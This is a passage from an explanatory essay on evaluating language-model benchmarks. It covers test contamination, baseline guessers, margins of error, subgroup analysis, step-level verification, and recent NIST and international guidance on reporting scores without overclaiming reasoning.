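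Probes on a model's activations have a similar weakness. A probe by Liu et al. did well when the seen and unseen texts had different dates. On models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, with seen and unseen questions from the same dataset, it scored 54.0 for questions seen once and 51.9 for those seen twice, where 50 is chance. Braun designed a probe with stricter controls, and one result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075). After Braun included the uncertainty in one of the corrections, p rose to 0.0745, so the result was inconclusive.

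Paraphrased test questions are the most serious problem for these checks. GSM8K has a question about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs per day. Suppose the training data contain a version in which a farmer called Tom collects 16 eggs from his hens each morning, with the same sums and the same answer. A search for long word sequences would find no match, and the order test and the strict rule used on ERNIE would probably miss it too. The model could still learn the answer from it. Yang et al. (2023) found that paraphrased test questions raise scores while evading searches for matching word sequences.

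Paraphrases also make it harder to distinguish leaking a test from practising for it. A developer who writes thousands of problems similar to GSM8K's has not leaked the test, but some of those problems may be so close to the test questions that training on them has nearly the same effect as a leak.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can reveal a leak even when the leaked copy is paraphrased. The new questions must be as difficult as the old ones, and the comparison detects only leaks that change the model's answers. Magar and Schwartz found that a model can memorise a test question without using that memory when it answers, and comparing scores would miss such a leak.

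## How to report a score without implying a mechanism

The claim that a model scores 90% on a set of word problems is much weaker than the claim that it solves them by reasoning. Researchers can make four claims of increasing strength, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores X on this test | The score, the number of questions, the prompt and the settings | Memorised answers and shortcuts |
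| The score holds on new questions | A fresh test set of similar difficulty | Shortcuts that also work on the new questions |
| The score holds where guessers fail | Baseline guessers, and results on the questions they get wrong | Cues that none of the guessers used |
| The model uses a particular intermediate step | Interventions on that step that change the answer as predicted | Kinds of input that nobody tested |

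Only the last is a claim about mechanism, and it covers only the kinds of input tested. For example, Liang and Pan's swaps support the claim that their small model carries the intermediate value forward on chains of three numbers modulo 50, but not the same claim about much longer chains or hidden-state reasoning in general.

Good evidence about a mechanism also doesn't imply a good score. Interventions confirmed that Pythia relies on its heuristic neurons for arithmetic, but it got only 30% of additions right.

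### Gain over a guesser

To compare a model with a baseline guesser, researchers can calculate how far the model gets from the guesser's score towards a perfect one:

gain = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a score of 70% is a gain of (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60%. If the baseline is instead a guesser that sees only the options and scores 40%, the same 70% is a gain of (70 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 50%. The gain is always 0% for the baseline guesser and 100% for a perfect score, which is not true of selectivity or the mirage score.

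The choice of baseline can change the reported gain a lot. RoBERTa's 91% on SNLI closes 86% of the gap between always giving the most common label and a perfect score, but 70% of the gap if the baseline is the version that saw only the hypothesis.

The gain does not measure the share of questions a model solved properly, since Feng and colleagues' guesser gained 15% just from seeing one extra word, the last noun of the premise. The gain is also unstable when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 90%, a score of 92% is a gain of 20%, and a score of 93% is a gain of 30%. Researchers should therefore report the baseline and the model's accuracy alongside the gain.

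### The uncertainty of a gap

Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 old questions right and 86% of 1,000 new ones. The gap is 4 points, but another sample of questions would have given a somewhat different figure. For two separate sets of questions, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is the accuracy on each set and n the number of questions. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.00009 + 0.00012), or 2.8 points, so the plausible range for the gap is 1.2 to 6.8 points. With 100 questions in each set, the margin would be 9 points and the gap could easily be chance.

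The margin covers only chance, so a larger sample won't separate the effect of harder questions from that of memorisation.

When two models answer the same questions, the margin of error on the gap between their scores depends on how often only one of them is right. Suppose they score 90% and 88% on the same 1,000 questions. If the first model alone is right on 30 questions and the second alone on 10, the gap is 2 points, give or take 1.2. If those numbers are 80 and 60, the gap is still 2 points, but the margin of error is 2.3. We can't distinguish these cases from the overall scores, so researchers should publish the result for every question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to analyse such data, for researchers with some statistical training.

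A score's margin also depends on what the score describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model gives the same answers every time, a score of 90% on 1,000 questions is its exact accuracy on those questions, but as an estimate for the wider population it has a margin of 1.9 points. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not in estimated accuracy on the wider population. The wider population contains only questions like those in the benchmark, so neither figure predicts the result of a shifted test.

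NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. This method gives narrower margins of error but needs more assumptions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. A fresh test set may therefore be easier or harder for models than the original, even if people consider the questions equally hard.

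### Results by subgroup

An average can hide the questions on which a shortcut fails. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to 900 of 1,000 questions.

| Model | 900 questions where the shortcut works | 100 questions where it fails | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Does equally well on both kinds | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Reporting the two groups separately makes the difference obvious, even though the smaller group has a margin of about 6 points.

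Researchers can group questions by whether a guesser answered them correctly, or by whether they contain a feature that should make a suspected rule fail, such as a variable after a minus sign. Separating leaked from unleaked questions is also useful, and gives more information than the Anti-Hack score.

It is best to choose the groups before seeing the results. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference where none exists.

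Two groups of questions can have the same average score but differ in how the scores vary. NIST reports that a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Each model answered repeated questions more consistently on the table problems than on the validity questions, but its scores varied more from one table problem to the next. A researcher looking for a shortcut might start by checking what the table problems that models reliably get wrong have in common.

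### What benchmark papers leave out

Most papers that introduce benchmarks don't report even a margin of error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini narrowed an initial 46,114 papers to 522, and 29 experts decided which of those to include.

The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made from the results.

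| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compare models with people | 32.4% |
| Report uncertainty or use statistical tests | 16.0% |

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale that works like the gain formula, with random choice as the baseline. For a question with three possible answers, that means they agreed 68% of the time. Coding errors are still unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

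Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define what they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the link between the test and their claims. To prepare for contamination, builders should test for leaks, keep some questions held out and check whether their source material appears in common training data.

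The choice of questions limits the claims a score can support. For example, competitors in the AIME can't use calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on the AIME therefore doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The recommendation to analyse errors is the most useful for finding shortcuts, because wrong answers can reveal the rule that produced them. An adder that answers 75 to 47 + 38 probably failed to carry, and a list of such answers would suggest this before anyone looked inside the network. Bean and colleagues found no error analysis in the original GSM8K paper. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

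### Checking the steps

A model's written working can provide more evidence than its final answers. Nwadike and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about reasoning. At Level 0, researchers report only whether the final answers are right. At Level 1, they also publish the model's steps but don't check them. At Level 2, they check every step, with a program where possible. Using a fresh test set doesn't raise a result above Level 0, because the result still covers only final answers.

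Level 2 has two measures. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps per solution, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. If one of two four-step solutions is entirely correct and the other has one wrong step, the step validity rate is 87.5% and the verified solution rate is 50%. In Barman and colleagues' addition test, Qwen3-32B had 90% accuracy but a verified solution rate of only 24%.

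A model may write correct steps without using them to produce its answer. To test for this, Nwadike and colleagues recommend changing steps and measuring the intervention faithfulness rate, which is how often the answer changes as expected. Suppose a solution contains the steps 3 × 10 = 30 and 8 × 5 = 40, followed by the total of 70. If a researcher changes the 30 to 50 and lets the model continue, a model that uses this step should answer 90. If 150 of 200 such changes produce the predicted answer, the rate is 75%.

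This measure's definition also allows researchers to count an expected fall in accuracy as a success, but a specific predicted answer is better evidence because almost any damage to a model can lower its accuracy. Researchers should also avoid changing the final result. If they change 70 to 75 and the model answers 75, it may just have copied the last number, as Liu's small models usually did.

Nwadike and colleagues want builders of reasoning benchmarks to supply a program that generates new questions and another that checks the steps. Where nobody can check the steps, they recommend describing the benchmark as a test of task performance. They also ask researchers to report limits on the length of a model's working, since a model may fail only because it reached the limit.

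### Official guidance

Official advice covers the first claim well and the others less thoroughly. In January 2026, NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising beyond what a benchmark was meant to measure. The draft also suggests publishing results for individual questions, which other researchers need to compare models on the same questions or form subgroups.

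In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide is for outside evaluators and builds on the NIST draft. It advises them to define precisely what they are measuring before they begin, because the definition limits the claims they can make afterwards. It also recommends inspecting questions by hand, comparing models with people or other models, and considering contamination, which keeping questions or answers private can reduce. But it explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, where evaluators can most easily turn a score into a claim about reasoning.

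The default template for models in NIST's draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) recommends that developers publish evaluation results, but makes subgroup results, tests under changed conditions and confidence intervals optional. A developer could therefore follow the template and publish a single percentage. The draft is open to revision, and recommending confidence intervals would be a small change.

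PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that NIST has also launched a programme to test models on data that developers can't see in advance, starting with models that read both images and text. Hiding the questions makes a high score less likely to come from memorised answers, but it could still come from shortcuts.

### Rewriting a results paragraph

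Here is an invented results paragraph of a familiar kind:

> Our model scores 90% on the test, up from 88% for the previous version. This shows that it has learned to reason through multi-step problems and can generalise to unseen questions.

With some more work, the same researchers could have written this:

> Our model correctly answered 90% of 1,000 held-out word problems with four options each (chance: 25%). The previous version scored 88% on the same problems. The difference is 2 points, give or take 2.3, so we do not claim an improvement. We split the original problems by template, so no template appears in both the training and test sets. We searched our fine-tuning data for 13-word sequences from the test and removed 14 matching problems before training. We could not search the base model's training data, so after training we had teachers write 1,000 new problems to the same specification.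 The model scored 86% on these, a fall of 4 points, give or take 2.8, which could reflect memorised answers or harder problems. A guesser given only the options scored 40% on the new problems, so our model closed 77% of the gap between the guesser and a perfect score. Our model correctly answered 94% of the problems the guesser got right and 81% of those it got wrong. We did not intervene on intermediate steps and make no claim about how the model finds its answers.

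The second version supports the third claim, at least for this guesser, because the model scored 81% on the 600 problems the guesser got wrong. The 13-point difference between the groups could mean that the cues helped, or that the problems the guesser got wrong were harder.

An intervention would support a stronger claim. Suppose the researchers took 200 two-step problems that use numbers below 100, replaced an intermediate value in each, and the model gave the answer they predicted in 170. They could then write that the model usually computes its answer to such problems from that value. They couldn't write that it "reasons through multi-step problems", because they tested only two steps and small numbers.

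### When performance is enough

Users often just need a model that works and have no reason to care how it works. A company that uses a model to sort invoices loses nothing from a shortcut that works on every invoice it receives. It does need to test the model on invoices like its own and have some way to notice when those invoices change. Mechanism matters even less when something else checks each answer. For example, a proof that passes a computer proof checker is correct whether the model derived it or remembered it.

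A single accuracy figure may not give users enough information about performance. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks, while another has an 80% chance on every task. Over five attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on 80 tasks and the second on only about 33. A user can assign the 20 tasks the first agent always fails to a person, but can't know in advance where the second will fail. In the researchers' tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally.

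Repeated attempts can reveal this difference without studying the mechanism. A trial at a new hospital would also have been enough to expose the X-ray network that recognised hospitals.

Knowing the mechanism matters more when users can't test the relevant conditions in advance. If they know that a network adds numbers without ever carrying, they can predict its answer to every sum, including those it gets wrong, which they couldn't do if they knew only that it scored 100% on sums without carrying. Such predictions assume that the network uses the same method on new inputs, so they are less certain than a direct test.

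How a model reaches its answers also matters when the claim is about what it has learned. Qwen scored higher on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, but the higher score couldn't show whether the model was recalling answers or working them out.
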